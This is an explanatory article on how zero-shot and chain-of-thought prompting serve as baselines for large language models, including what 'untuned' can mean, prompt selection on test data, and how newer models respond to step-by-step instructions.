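# Zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting as baselines for large language models: what counts as an untuned comparison

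## What zero-shot and chain-of-thought baselines are, and what "untuned" can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text a user gives it is the prompt. Researchers who build on such a model usually report how much better their system does than the model alone. They may have trained the model further on examples of one task (fine-tuning), linked several copies of it into a workflow, or written software that feeds it documents and checks its output. The result is a specialised system, and the model underneath is its backbone. The baseline is the simpler method the system is compared with. Two baselines recur in these papers. One is the same backbone with a plain, or zero-shot, prompt. The other is the same backbone with a prompt that makes it write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting.

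Authors often call such a baseline untuned, meaning roughly that nobody adjusted it to score well. The word has at least four meanings, and the size of the reported improvement can depend on which one the authors mean.

### Four ways to put one question

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) writes a prompt as a sum of three parts: instruction + examples + question. The examples are optional. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) calls a prompt few-shot if it includes a few solved examples of the task, and zero-shot if it consists of a template alone. Here is one invented question in the four common forms.

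| Prompt | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more. How many rolls does the baker have? The answer is |
| Few-shot | A bus carries 12 people. 5 get off and 9 get on. How many people are on the bus? The answer is 16. A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more. How many rolls does the baker have? The answer is |
| Few-shot CoT | A bus carries 12 people. 5 get off and 9 get on. How many people are on the bus? After 5 get off, 12 − 5 = 7 remain. After 9 get on, there are 7 + 9 = 16. The answer is 16. A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more. How many rolls does the baker have? |
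| Zero-shot CoT | A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more. How many rolls does the baker have? Let's think step by step. |

Few-shot CoT, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adds a worked solution before each example's answer in an ordinary few-shot prompt, so that the model will imitate the working as well as the format. Most of their arithmetic tests used eight such examples. Zero-shot CoT, which Kojima and colleagues introduced later, replaces the examples with one general sentence. A paper that reports only "a CoT baseline" therefore doesn't specify whether the model saw any solved problems.

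The zero-shot version also needs answer extraction, a rule or second prompt that turns the model's text into an answer that can be scored. A few-shot prompt includes examples that end in a phrase such as "The answer is 16", but after "Let's think step by step" the model may end its response in any way. Kojima and colleagues queried the model twice, first for the reasoning and then for the answer. The second prompt included the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

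### The apparent gap

Let P stand for the prompting protocol, which is everything the researchers fix when they query and score the model. On a test of n questions the backbone's score is usually an average,

S(backbone, P) = (1/n) Σ J(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the answer extracted from the model's output under P, and J is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (or a partial mark, on some tests). The apparent gap is then

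G(P) = S(system) − S(backbone, P).

As an invented example, suppose a specialised system scores 75, and we compare that score with its backbone model's score under three different prompts. The backbone scores 60 with a plain prompt, which leaves a gap of 15 points. It scores 68 with a step-by-step instruction, which reduces the gap to 7, and 70 with a prompt that a search program has optimised on labelled questions, which reduces it to 5.

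This does not necessarily mean the system is worth only 5 points. Its prompts may already contain a step-by-step instruction, in which case the 15 points include the effect of that instruction alone. The search program might also improve the system's prompts, in which case 75 is too low. G(P) depends on a pair of protocols, and a reader needs to know both to interpret it.

The formula also requires that both methods use the same backbone. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped that condition in *What Survives the Next Model?*. They took 35 techniques from a 2026 software engineering conference and compared each with a single prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model wrote the prompts from the text of the papers, and nobody refined them. The single prompt beat between 37% and 63% of the techniques. The result suggests how long such techniques stay useful,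 but it cannot show what they added to the models they were built on, because the model and the method changed together.

### The parts of a protocol that researchers can tune

Even a simple test can be run in many ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The libraries differ on several of the points below.

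- The wording of the instruction. Two of the four libraries tell the model to think step by step and two do not. Some also add a system message, a standing instruction placed before the question.
- The solved examples, if any: how many, which ones and in what order. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test between 54.3% and 93.4%.
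- Answer extraction. Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the model's final output, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and one model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15% where random guessing would earn 25%.
- Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. The four libraries' defaults run from 0.0 to 1.0.
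- The token budget, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model that reaches its limit mid-reasoning may never give an answer. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some companies that serve the model allow fewer.
- The number of samples. Researchers can take one answer, or draw several reasoning chains and keep the most common answer (self-consistency). They can also count a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure written pass@k, which is a much easier standard.
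- Tools and memory. On longer tasks a harness, the software around the model, supplies its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

Some of these choices affect scores more than others. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11%.

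### Why the choice of data matters

Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the best one has tuned the prompt on the data used to compare them. Machine learning researchers normally divide labelled data, meaning questions with known answers, into three sets. They fit the model on the training data, or draw the prompt's examples from it. They compare candidate prompts and settings on the validation data, then use the test data once, for the score they report.

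Choosing a prompt on the test data inflates its score even if no prompt is better than any other. Suppose a researcher tries 16 prompts on 100 test questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of 16 independent scores lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 78%. On new questions it would score about 70%. With 1,000 test questions, the inflation is about 2.6 points. In practice, all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. The apparent gap between the system and the baseline shrinks if researchers chose only the baseline's prompt this way, and grows if they chose only the system's settings this way.

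Choosing a prompt on validation data avoids the problem of luck, but it can use many labelled examples that the term "few-shot" doesn't count. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much those examples help. They tested nine models on factual recall across 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, with about 12 candidate prompts for each relation. Prompts chosen using only five labelled examples scored on average 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the prompts with the best held-out accuracy. Some of that difference may be luck of the kind just calculated, since they appear to have picked the best prompts by the same accuracy they report. They argue that choosing prompts on many labelled examples is a separate setting, which they call "tuned few-shot learning".

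*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that work together on AI testing, suggests that evaluators use two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It lists tuning on the data used for final results among the most common and consequential mistakes in such evaluations. The mistake is often hard to avoid with older benchmarks. Most of the datasets Wei and colleagues used, for example, had only a test set, so they wrote their eight examples by hand.

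### Four meanings of "untuned"

No standard defines "untuned." *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. In published comparisons, the word can mean any of the following.

"Untuned" can mean using one prompt for all tasks. Kojima and colleagues used the same step-by-step sentence for arithmetic, common sense and logic puzzles, although their answer-extraction phrase varied with the answer format. Most leaderboards instead use a fixed template for each task and apply it to every model.

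"Untuned" can mean that no labelled task data was used to choose the prompt. A few-shot prompt can meet this definition even though it contains labelled examples, as long as nobody chose it by comparing prompts on labelled questions. Wei and colleagues state that their examples "did not undergo prompt engineering". Outsiders can rarely check such statements, and Perez and colleagues doubt some of them because they find it unclear how anyone could design an elaborate method without looking at validation scores.

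"Untuned" can mean using the provider's default settings. Epoch AI runs each model at its API's default temperature, with an empty system prompt. Defaults differ between models, so this can conflict with treating all models identically. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it tests all models under identical conditions. It sets the temperature to 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the model's developer recommends another value.

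"Untuned" can mean that both sides of the comparison get the same tuning effort. The baseline may be heavily tuned, as long as the system was tuned no more. Perez and colleagues state this precisely for data: a method that uses some labelled examples for training and more for validation should be compared with one that can use the same total. One could count prompts tried, samples drawn or tokens used in the same way.

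The invented system from earlier shows how these can differ. Suppose its developers tried 40 versions of its instructions on 500 labelled validation questions before it scored 75 on the test.

| Baseline (invented) | Score | One prompt for all tasks | No labelled data used to choose | Provider's defaults | Same effort as the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer the question.", at default settings | 60 | yes | yes | yes | no |
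| "Let's think step by step.", temperature set to 0 | 68 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best of 40 instructions on the same 500 questions, at default settings | 70 | no | no | yes | yes |

The plain prompt is untuned in three senses, and the system beats it by the largest margin. The optimised prompt fails the two tests for "untuned" that most people would think of first, but it is the only baseline given the same opportunity for tuning as the system.

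Kojima and colleagues compared their prompt with other phrases on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and it scored highest. If that comparison guided their choice, the prompt was tuned on MultiArith, even though they used the same prompt for every task.

### Two aims

Which meaning of "untuned" matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. One purpose is to measure how a model performs in ordinary use. In *simple-evals*, a small testing library it stopped updating for new models in July 2025, OpenAI favours zero-shot CoT with simple instructions, which it considers "a better reflection of the models' performance in realistic usage". OpenAI regards few-shot and role-play prompts as leftovers from testing base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

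Someone at a chat window types a plain question, but a company that builds a product on a model will probably work on the prompt first. Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the software firm SAP, describe optimising the prompt for each model as common industry practice. They call tests with one fixed prompt model-centric and tests with an optimised prompt application-centric, and they found that the two can rank the same models differently.

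The other purpose is to measure what a new method adds. Realism matters less here, but the baseline should differ from the system only in the method, with the same backbone, labelled data, token budget and opportunities to revise prompts that do badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a related distinction. It wants evaluators to score all outputs by the same criteria, but it lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

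In the invented numbers, the gap of 15 is the relevant one for a person who now types plain questions and is considering the specialised system. A reviewer judging whether the method was worth inventing should look at the gap of 5, after checking that the researchers kept the test questions out of the search for the optimised prompt.

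## The 2022 experiments behind "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues offered their one-sentence instruction as a method, and hoped it would also serve as the "minimal strongest zero-shot baseline" that more elaborate techniques would have to beat on difficult reasoning tests. They published results under several protocols, so readers can check how much the instruction's success depended on its exact wording and on how the researchers extracted answers.

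### The missing baseline

Wei and colleagues had introduced few-shot CoT a few months earlier and compared it with ordinary few-shot prompting. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Google's PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of the test problems with ordinary few-shot prompting and 56.9% with few-shot CoT.

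Wei and colleagues tried three variants of their prompt to find out why it helped. In one, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In another, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning. In the last, it gave its reasoning after the answer. None of these helped much on GSM8K, so the written steps seem to matter.

However, they reported no results without solved examples. They noted that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but their experiments couldn't show how much of the 39-point gain required the examples. Kojima and colleagues reported results without examples for PaLM 540B and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

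| GSM8K accuracy (%) | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answers only | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Few-shot CoT | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| Gain of few-shot CoT over few-shot | 33.1 | 39.0 |
| Gain of few-shot CoT over zero-shot CoT | 8.0 | 13.9 |

Each column uses the same model throughout. A general sentence alone produced about three quarters of the gain on text-davinci-002 and about two thirds on PaLM. This is consistent with the finding by Wei and colleagues that worked solutions improve a few-shot prompt. But a reader who attributed all 39 points to the eight hand-written solutions would have greatly overestimated their value.

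### One question, two prompts

Zero-shot CoT queries the model twice. In one of the questions Kojima and colleagues used, a spaceship flies 0.5 light-years from Earth to one planet, 0.1 to a second planet and 0.1 back to Earth, and the model has to give the total distance.

1. The researchers' program sends the question, followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The sentence stands at the start of the answer, so the model continues from it. In this case text-davinci-002 listed the three legs of the journey and added them up to 0.7 light-years.
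2. The program sends all of that text back, including the model's working, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continued with "0.7 light-years".
3. A short script keeps the first number it finds, 0.7, and compares it with the correct answer.

The plain baseline skips the first step. The program sends the question followed by "The answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model has to produce a number straight away.

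The script uses crude rules, such as keeping the first capital letter on multiple-choice questions. When text-davinci-002 was asked to choose what a person needs to get in shape, it answered "B, C, and D", which this rule counts as B, the correct answer. Responses were also limited to 128 tokens for every model except PaLM, which had 256. The limit may have cut some of the longer GSM8K solutions short.

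With this procedure, text-davinci-002's accuracy on the 600 MultiArith problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

### The distance to a fine-tuned system

Kojima and colleagues listed their GSM8K results next to those of two systems that Cobbe and colleagues had built by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the dataset's roughly 7,500 training problems. The first system writes a single solution to each problem and scored 33%. The second writes 100 solutions and returns the one rated highest by a verifier, another model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. It scored 55%. The apparent gap between this second system and text-davinci-002 depends heavily on the prompt.

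| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | GSM8K score | Gap to the system with a verifier (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4 | 44.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7 | 14.3 |
| Few-shot CoT, eight examples | 48.7 | 6.3 |

The system without a verifier scores 22.6 points above the zero-shot prompt but 7.7 points below zero-shot CoT.

None of these gaps measures what fine-tuning or verification adds to a model, because the underlying models differ. Cobbe and colleagues started from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The later text-davinci-002 had further training, and Kojima and colleagues could find no official figure for its size. None of these papers tested text-davinci-002 with the same fine-tuning and a verifier, which might have raised its score well above 55% or added little.

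The system had the advantage of a calculator and 100 attempts at each problem, while each baseline wrote one solution without a calculator. Extra attempts can raise scores substantially. When Kojima and colleagues applied self-consistency to PaLM 540B, its zero-shot CoT score on GSM8K rose from 43.0% to 70.1%. That is well above the system's 55%, though PaLM has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The 55% figure also comes from a single training run.

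Another reason to distrust the gap of 44.6 is that the training problems came with written solutions, so the fine-tuned models had learned to show their working. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model, with 6 billion parameters, to output only the answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The zero-shot comparison therefore compares a system that reasons in writing with a model that must answer at once, and some of the difference comes from the writing rather than from the specialised training.

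### What the extraction phrase does to the baseline

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests with two extraction phrases. Their default phrase described the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is". The generic phrase was "The answer is" for every format. For zero-shot CoT they put "Therefore" in front of both. The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy with the default phrase first and the generic phrase second. The last column is the difference between the two methods.

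| Dataset | Answer format | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Gain from CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | number | 74.6 / 78.7 | 78.0 / 78.7 | 3.4 / 0.0 |
| AddSub | number | 72.2 / 77.0 | 69.6 / 74.7 | −2.6 / −2.3 |
| MultiArith | number | 17.7 / 22.7 | 78.7 / 79.3 | 61.0 / 56.6 |
| GSM8K | number | 10.4 / 12.5 | 40.7 / 40.5 | 30.3 / 28.0 |
| AQUA-RAT | multiple choice | 22.4 / 22.4 | 33.5 / 31.9 | 11.1 / 9.5 |
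| SVAMP | number | 58.8 / 58.7 | 62.1 / 63.7 | 3.3 / 5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | multiple choice | 68.8 / 72.6 | 64.6 / 64.0 | −4.2 / −8.6 |
| StrategyQA | yes or no | 12.7 / 54.3 | 54.8 / 52.3 | 42.1 / −2.0 |
| Date Understanding | multiple choice | 49.3 / 33.6 | 67.5 / 61.8 | 18.2 / 28.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | multiple choice | 31.3 / 29.7 | 52.4 / 52.9 | 21.1 / 23.2 |
| Last Letters | free text | 0.2 / – | 57.6 / – | 57.4 / – |
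| Coin Flip | yes or no | 12.8 / 53.8 | 91.4 / 87.8 | 78.6 / 34.0 |

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, CoT scores 42 points above the plain baseline with the default phrase and slightly below it with the generic phrase. Almost all of that change comes from the baseline, which scores only 12.7% with the default phrase. Random guessing would get about half of the questions right, so lack of knowledge can't easily explain that score. Most likely, the model often continued the default phrase with text containing neither "yes" nor "no", which the script could not score as correct. If about half of its usable answers were right, only about a quarter of its responses were usable.

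In the Coin Flip task, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each either flipped it or left it alone. Changing the phrase again raises the plain baseline from far below chance to roughly chance, which shrinks the gain from 78.6 points to 34.0. A gain remains because zero-shot CoT scores about 90% with either phrase. The model could do this task when it wrote out the flips, but apparently not when it had to answer directly.

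Averaged over the eleven datasets with both results, the gain from CoT is 23.8 points with the default phrase and 15.6 with the generic one. The two yes-or-no datasets account for nearly all of the difference. The choice of phrase changes little on the arithmetic problems, and the generic phrase lowers the plain baseline's score on Date Understanding, so neither phrase gives a fair comparison on every dataset. Kojima and colleagues did not claim the StrategyQA gain. They wrote that their method brings no improvement on common-sense tasks, although their default results alone would have supported a much more favorable claim.

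### Was the phrase untuned?

The same researchers compared 16 sentences on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. Nine of them encourage reasoning in some way.

| Sentence at the start of the answer | MultiArith accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
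| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| (zero-shot, no such sentence) | 17.7 |

The other seven were misleading or irrelevant, such as "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%) and "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%), and none did noticeably better than the plain prompt. So the effect comes from encouraging the model to reason, but its size depends on the phrase. The gain over the plain prompt is 61 points with the standard phrase, 49 on average across the nine, and 28 with the weakest of them.

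Luck probably contributed very little to the winning prompt's score. With 600 questions, sampling error on an accuracy of 78.7% is about 1.7 points, and the winner beat "First," by only eight questions. Selection can instead find a prompt that really suits this model, scoring about 12 points higher than a typical alternative.

It is unclear whether Kojima and colleagues chose the phrase based on this comparison. They present the comparison as a test of robustness, and they may have settled on the phrase beforehand. They tested the nine encouraging sentences in April and May 2022, along with their main GPT-3 experiments, and added the other seven in August. Given these dates, they could have chosen the phrase before or after the comparison.

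If the comparison did guide the choice, 600 labelled answers helped select the phrase. Perez and colleagues would count those answers among the examples the method used, because they treat the prompt as part of the learning algorithm. By the same rule, they warn against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. On that view, a new paper that tests "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith may benefit from MultiArith's labels even if its authors never looked at them.

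Perez and colleagues found that it is hard to choose a good prompt with only a few labelled examples. They tested standard selection methods on the factual-recall tasks described earlier. One method is cross-validation, in which the researcher holds out each of five examples in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the prompt and the other four. The selected prompts closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, cross-validation beat a random choice only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. Choosing a prompt with no labels at all is harder still, and they left open whether anyone can do so in a "true zero-shot setting". An arbitrary prompt uses no data but tends to be poor, and trial and error uses human judgement as a form of supervision.

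Whatever tuning took place on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 can't explain the size of the phrase's gains elsewhere. Kojima and colleagues compared candidate sentences only on MultiArith, then used the phrase unchanged on all 12 datasets, and accuracy on GSM8K still nearly quadrupled. The phrase also improved the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a model from a different company, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

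Few-shot CoT depends much more on the task. When Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from CommonsenseQA and then tested it on MultiArith, it scored 27.0%, compared with 78.7% using "Let's think step by step". Perez and colleagues would still not call that sentence label-free, because they treat choosing a method on one dataset and testing it on others as a different setting from learning without such data. But Kojima and colleagues chose among at most nine hand-written sentences, which is very little tuning compared with what followed.

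### Automatic search beats the phrase

Kojima and colleagues had left open how to create better phrases automatically. Within months, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) tried this on the same model, text-davinci-002, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They collected reasoning the model had written after "Let's think step by step" and discarded every case with a wrong final answer. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining reasoning as probable as possible. The search selected "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

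The model scored 82.0% on MultiArith with this phrase, 3.3 points more than with the standard one, and 43.0% on GSM8K, 2.3 points more. Both gains are small, and the second is not much larger than the sampling error on 1,319 questions. The new phrase improved results on six of the 12 datasets. The search also relied on correct answers from the same tasks that Zhou and colleagues used for the final comparison, and they mention no separate questions for the final score. In a truthfulness experiment in the same paper, they used 100 labelled questions to choose instructions and said that the results were not "true few-shot learning" in the sense of Perez and colleagues.

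In a larger search at Google DeepMind, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had one language model write instructions for another, as described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. At each step, the first model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. The second model then uses each new instruction to answer a fixed 3.5% of the GSM8K training set, about 260 problems. A run has 200 steps by default, so it can test up to 1,600 instructions.

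With PaLM 2-L, a successor to PaLM, as the second model, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test set, against 71.8% for the standard phrase. The search beat the standard phrase within its first six steps, when it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%.

The 80.2% is probably a little too high, because Yang and colleagues usually set aside no validation data and their results tables show the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. But sampling error at that score is only about 1.1 points, so luck cannot account for the 8.4-point lead. Three other models also wrote instructions for PaLM 2-L that beat the standard phrase, scoring 74.5% to 79.9%.

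The two searches show how much a phrase's effectiveness can depend on the model. Text-bison in the table is another Google model, trained to follow instructions.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning phrase | 10.4 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 40.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Phrase found by Zhou and colleagues | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
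| Best phrase found by Yang and colleagues | – | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The phrase Zhou and colleagues found scored slightly higher than the standard one on the model they used in their search, but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. A researcher who adopted it as an improved baseline would have made PaLM 2-L look weak. Even small changes in wording had large effects on that model. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%, even though it roughly combines the first prompt with the standard phrase.

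Moving to other datasets caused less trouble. Yang and colleagues tested the "deep breath" instruction, which they had found using GSM8K, on MultiArith, where PaLM 2-L scored 95.3% with it and 85.7% with the standard phrase. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the scores were 54.3% and 44.9%. At least for arithmetic, the search had found an instruction that also helped outside GSM8K.

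On text-bison, the standard phrase scored only 7.6 points higher than no phrase, compared with 37.8 on PaLM 2-L, and the best instruction found by search added another 4.1. Some of that 4.1 may come from position, since the standard phrase came before the question and the best instruction after it. Of the four instructions that different models wrote for text-bison, two beat the standard phrase, one tied with it and one did worse.

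Searching for a prompt can also produce one that does worse than the standard phrase. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure of Yang and colleagues on GSM8K with smaller models, including three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. The searched prompt scored higher than the standard phrase on the smallest (29.81% to 24.26%), but lower on the middle one (31.24% to 32.75%) and the largest (27.98% to 39.35%). The searched prompt for the largest model was "The correlation is present", which has no obvious bearing on grade-school arithmetic. Reporting it as that model's optimised baseline, instead of using the standard phrase, would have increased a competing system's margin by more than 11 points.

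## The step-by-step instruction on models that already reason

Models in 2022 usually wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" led them to, but many newer models do so even without such a prompt. A paper that lists "zero-shot" and "zero-shot CoT" as separate baselines for these newer models may therefore be testing nearly the same condition twice.

Developers used two methods to get models to reason without a step-by-step instruction. They trained ordinary chat models on many worked solutions, so these models now show steps in their visible answers. They also built reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to generate a long chain of thought before answering. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, traces the second method to OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and notes that the strongest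 open models now reason by default.

### How much of the gain remains

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GSM8K with three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral had special training in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model that does well on reasoning tests, and Llama 3.1 is a general model with no particular emphasis on reasoning.

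| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Gain from the sentence | 2.3 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Best few-shot CoT score, examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |

On the same test, the step-by-step instruction had raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 30.3 points. Llama still gains a lot from it, apparently because it sometimes answers first and reasons afterwards. When asked how much water a mixture of two drinks contains, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct total of 15, and then went back to 16.

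Pushkin and colleagues averaged ten runs, but the models always chose the most probable next token, so a prompt without examples should give the same answers each time. The ten runs mainly show the effect of using different examples in the few-shot prompts. With 1,319 questions, gains of 2.3 points are close to the limit of what chance could produce.

Older results can look much more favorable to CoT because the plain condition was different. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences that year. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

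Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. For comparison, however, they told the models to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the output. Their results therefore show which tasks benefit from written reasoning, but not what the instruction adds to a model that would have reasoned anyway, as they noted ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did by default on reasoning problems.

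### Worked examples as a handicap

Few-shot CoT was the stronger of the two CoT baselines in 2022, but some newer models score lower with it than with the bare question. Mathstral scored at least 9.6 points lower when given worked examples from GSM8K's training set. Its developer had reported 77.1% with few-shot CoT, but Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce that figure. A new method that brought Mathstral to 84% would appear to gain about seven points over the reported score, even though the model reaches almost the same accuracy with the bare question. Pushkin and colleagues call few-shot CoT a "degraded baseline" for such models.

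The evidence for Qwen2.5 is less clear than the paper suggests. The text gives 83.4% as the model's highest few-shot score, about five points below the plain prompt. But the results table also lists 87.6%, from four examples and a second prompt asking for the final number, which reduces the difference to one point.

Answer extraction has a much larger effect on this model. With a single worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a script looked for the dataset's answer format (four hash marks and a number) and 86.9% when a second prompt asked for the answer. The model could evidently solve most of the problems, but it rarely copied the format after seeing it once.

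Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar problem in widely used testing software. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, with one run for each prompt. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so what they label "zero-shot" is zero-shot CoT. The software took the last number in the response as the answer, which was often not the number in the box. Worked examples seemed to help because they showed models the format the software needed. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the software, zero-shot CoT beat few-shot CoT on GSM8K.

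They then tried several established methods for choosing eight examples. For most of the stronger models, the examples made no difference or lowered accuracy. Even replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm, which suggests that the content of the examples had little effect on these models. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still improved with examples. A few-shot CoT baseline therefore raises the accuracy of older models and may lower that of newer ones.

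Two prompts can have nearly the same average score but fail on different questions. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with zero-shot CoT and 182 wrong with eight examples, but only 91 problems were wrong under both prompts. The choice of prompt changed whether the model answered correctly on about one question in seven.

### When the sentence does nothing, or harm

In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to replicate several published prompting effects for *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They chose 150 questions by hand from each of five benchmarks, leaving out flawed questions, and tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by 0% on average. The largest average gain on any benchmark, 2.8 points on the arithmetic test NumGLUE, was not statistically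 significant. GPT-4o's average response grew from 531 to 931 characters, with almost no change in accuracy.

The largest effect was a loss of 11.3 points, for Llama 3-70B on StrategyQA. It was statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 30 combinations of model and benchmark, chance alone would produce one or two such results on average. The replication doesn't refute the 2022 findings, because three of the five benchmarks test common sense or school science, and Kojima and colleagues had already found no benefit on common-sense tasks. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that newer models learned in training to reason by default, though they found no significant gain even for GPT-3.5, which often did not reason by default.

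Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. They mainly studied a prompt that casts the model as an expert, but also published scores for a plain prompt with and without "Let's think step by step". Adding that sentence raised GSM8K scores for 13 of the 20 models, and the average gain across all 20 was 1.1 points. Most of that gain came from three small or older models, Mistral-7B and two Granite models with 2 billion parameters. The other 17 gained 0.2 points on average.

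On AQuA-RAT, the algebra test, the step-by-step instruction lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 80.3% to 67.7%. Chance would not easily produce a drop that large on 254 questions, but the cause may be answer extraction. Khan and colleagues used a single prompt, without the second query that Kojima and colleagues used to obtain the answer, and their script generally took the first text that matched the answer format, which could be an option the model later rejected.

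Results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, support the same conclusion. The effect of the sentence ranged from a loss of 52.6 points to a gain of 28.4. Gemma3-12b fell from 85.4% to 32.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The drop is unlikely to mean that the model lost its knowledge of elementary science.

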